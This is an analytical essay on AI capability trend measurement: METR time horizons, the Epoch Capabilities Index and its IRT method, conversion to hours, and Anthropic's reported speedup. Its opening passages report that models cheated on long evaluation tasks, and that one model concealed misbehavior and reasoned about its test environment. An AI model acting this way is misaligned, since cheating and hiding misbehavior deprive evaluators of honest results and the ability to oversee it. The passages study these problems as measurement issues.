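Under the strict rule, Sol's horizon was slightly shorter than Opus 4.6's had been in February. With the runs dropped, it was almost six times as long. The interval is so wide in that case because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

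METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it did not think Sol was far ahead of other leading models. That judgment is reasonable, but because it relies partly on the trend, Sol can't be independent evidence that the trend continued.

METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. A new task suite or scaffold could therefore change measured horizons by encouraging or discouraging cheating, even if the models' abilities stayed the same.

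The problem also appeared outside these two evaluations. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that some apparently successful runs on long tasks had involved cheating.

If cheating becomes more common over time, counting passes obtained by cheating as failures may make growth look too slow, because newer models lose credit for tasks they could have done without cheating. Counting those passes as successes makes growth look too fast. Calculating every model's time horizon both ways would show how much the trend depends on this choice, but only for cheating that reviewers detect.

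Cheating may become harder to detect. METR observed that Sol sometimes concealed misbehavior and often reasoned about the test environment. It warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. In the ten-run example, missing three of the six runs that cheated would raise the recorded success rate from 20 to 50 percent. If this happened at every task length, the estimated horizon would be about five times too long, even under the strict rule.

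## Do measures that do without human times agree?

Contamination and cheating can distort any test, but errors in human times affect only the measures that use those times. A scale without human times can therefore show whether such errors created the recent speedup. The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. On this index, progress since spring 2024 has been almost twice as fast as before. Getting a doubling time from the index requires converting its points into hours, and the usual conversions rely on METR's horizons.

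### Joining 38 benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind the index. They collected 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and used no tasks from METR's suites. Their formula is the two-parameter IRT model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, or slope. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

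Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Suppose α is 4 for both, and the old benchmark has a difficulty of 1.0. Model P scores 50 percent on it, so P's ability is 1.0. Model Q scores 88 percent, so Q's ability is 1.5. Q then scores 12 percent on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.0. If model R scores 50 percent on the new benchmark, R's ability is 2.0. Q's results therefore place P and R one unit apart, even though P and R were never tested on the same benchmark.

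A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points.

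The method predicts benchmark scores fairly well, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent made little difference in cross-validation. But a single ability score doesn't capture specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken, while Gemini models did roughly the opposite.

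### A faster pace from 2024

From 2023 onward, the leading models gained 0.55 units (about 13 ECI points) a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's slope to change once, the best fit put the change in spring 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. In a separate analysis of data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

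Ho and colleagues tested their method for finding such breaks on simulated benchmark scores. With moderate noise, the method detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none, and the rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. The ratio of 1.95 is also just below the threshold of 2 they had set. The break alone is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's later forecasting comparison is stronger evidence, because separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted later ECI scores better than one line did.

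The choice of benchmarks has a moderate effect on the overall growth rate. Ho and colleagues dropped random benchmarks and refitted the model 100 times, and the middle 95 percent of the growth rates ran from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year. They didn't report the same test for the 2024 break. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the overall rate to 0.42 and the speedup to about 1.7.

They also checked whether developers' favorite benchmarks inflate the scores. They fitted abilities separately on benchmarks for which a major developer had published results and on those for which none had. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. A constant advantage of that size would not change the growth rate, but one that grew from zero to 0.12 over two years would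 add 0.06 units a year, about a tenth of the measured growth.

### From points to hours

The ECI's zero is arbitrary, as on any IRT scale, so its scores have no meaningful doubling time. Epoch AI says only that equal gains should be equally impressive, whether from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150.

To get hours, Ho and colleagues matched abilities to METR's horizons. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models with both measures and kept the rest to test it:

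horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line fit well, with an R² of 0.85. The table compares its results for six models with METR's horizons on TH1. The data used to fit the line may have included some of these models.

| Model | Ability | Converted horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 min | 9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
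| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

The two largest errors are for Claude models, whose METR horizons are longer than their general ability predicts. This fits their strength in programming, which dominates METR's suite. A shift in the lead from OpenAI to Anthropic could therefore speed up horizon growth without the same change in the ECI.

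By this formula, one doubling corresponds to 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, which Epoch AI rounds to 5. At the growth rate of 0.55 units a year, the doubling time is 4.1 months. The paper gives about five months in its text and about four in a footnote. The slopes on either side of the 2024 break give doubling times of 6.4 months before it and 3.3 months after.

These figures resemble METR's partly because METR's horizons determined how many points make a doubling. If METR had overestimated the times of long tasks, the conversion would reproduce the error. The ratio between the two growth rates doesn't depend on the conversion, as long as the relationship between points and doublings is a straight line.

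There is some reason to doubt that the relationship between ECI and METR's log horizons is a straight line. A straight line implies that both measures speed up at the same time and by the same factor. Epoch AI found that ECI's growth rate rose by almost 90 percent in April 2024, while the growth rate of METR's log horizons rose by 40 percent in October 2024. Chance could explain part of this mismatch, because there are so few models near the breaks. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would also make a single conversion rate misleading for that range.

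Small errors in the conversion matter much more outside the range of the data. The fit uses roughly 16 models and has an R² of 0.85, which implies a standard error of about 10 percent on the slope of 3.69. If the line pivots around an ability of 2.1, near the middle of the data, an error of that size changes o3's horizon by about 16 percent. At an ability of 4.4, which Ho and colleagues project for October 2028, it changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3.

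The forecast for that date is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is 11.5 times the lower end. Uncertainty in the yearly growth of ability would produce almost exactly that ratio by itself, so the interval appears to leave out uncertainty in the conversion from ability to horizon. The forecast is also sensitive to rounding, since an ability of 4.4 gives about 11 weeks and an ability of about 4.5 gives 17. These weeks have 168 hours, so 17 of them equal about 71 working weeks of 40 hours.

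Conversions for one developer's models can look much more precise. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI read the scores off Anthropic's chart and matched them to METR's time horizons. The fit had an R² above 0.99.

| Model | Predicted 50 percent horizon | Predicted 80 percent horizon |
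|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The consultant expected METR to be unable to check the 50 percent figures because the longest task in TH1.1 takes 30 hours. Any errors in METR's horizons also carry over into the predictions, even if the fit is close. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 12 hours with the standard method to about 7 hours with private tasks only. Mythos Preview's predicted horizon of about 40 hours is 3.4 times the 12-hour figure. The same multiple of 7 hours would be about 24 hours. Naam's estimate from the public ECI, 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, extends a conversion even further beyond what METR has measured.

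### Anthropic's steeper line

The AECI was also the main public evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. From this and other evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

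The benchmark estimate alone is less certain than its 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval accounts for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit about equally well.

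Such assumptions matter when benchmarks are saturated, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly are. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 97 to 99 percent represents 14 times as much ability as one from 50 to 52 percent. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so an analyst may have to count it as something lower. Counting it as 99.9 percent instead of 99 percent raises its log odds from 4.6 to 6.9. The public index has the same problem. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the value used for perfect scores affects that version's results.

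The speedups span a very wide range when expressed as doubling times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports a trend of about 29 points a year since October 2025 and implies about 15 points a year before that. The table converts these rates to doubling times at 5 points per doubling.

| Speedup | AECI points a year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (pace before October 2025) | 15 | 3.9 months |
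| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 17 | 3.6 months |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 29 | 2.1 months |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 44 | 1.4 months |

No one has measured horizons that double every two months. The reported doubling time on TH2 is 3.6 months, but that figure isn't specific to Anthropic and may cover earlier years.

The size of the speedup also depends on where the analyst puts the break. Anthropic's April 2026 estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The highest came from putting the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, so the steeper line covered very little time. METR's central estimate, which uses more models, is near the bottom of that range.

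Part of the rise may be a single jump. Mythos began a new and more capable family of Claude models. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched METR's chart well. METR's data on later unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no lasting change in pace.

When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change.

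The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic was catching up. In the public ECI, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration set the pace of the best available models first and Anthropic's did so later, so the two doublings did not combine into a fourfold speedup. If both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's recent trend is poor evidence of a new acceleration across the industry. METR instead thinks AI assistance is probably the main cause.

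Outsiders can replot the published scores, but they can't check much of the other evidence METR used because Anthropic redacted it. The redacted material included measures of algorithmic progress, which could have helped show whether the benchmark trend reflects better methods or closer tuning to the tests.

### What the measures have in common

The ECI is good evidence that errors in human task times did not create the 2024 speedup, because it uses no human times. It is much weaker evidence against other explanations. The ECI and METR's measure cover many of the same models, and both include a lot of programming. If developers train mainly on problems that a program can check, both will overstate progress on other work. Contamination can also raise both, since a model's training data may include public benchmark questions as well as METR's public tasks.

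Shared errors reduce the value of a second measure. Averaging two equally noisy growth rates would cut the error by 29 percent if their errors were independent, but by only 5 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores are even closer to METR's horizons because both come from the same runs. Kinniment and colleagues also added an index called MCI to METR's November update.

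Epoch AI looked for acceleration in two other measures that don't use human times. A mathematics index, built from results on individual questions, showed a clear speedup. An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems, did not, and a single straight line fit it best. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The difference between the two results is what one would expect if the speedup were limited to the kinds of work that developers target. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

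Measuring revenue requires neither benchmarks nor human times. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 7.2, 5.4 and 4.0 months. The similarity to the horizon figures may be a coincidence, since revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt AI. Overall growth can also speed up without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so overall growth rose as Anthropic's share increased.
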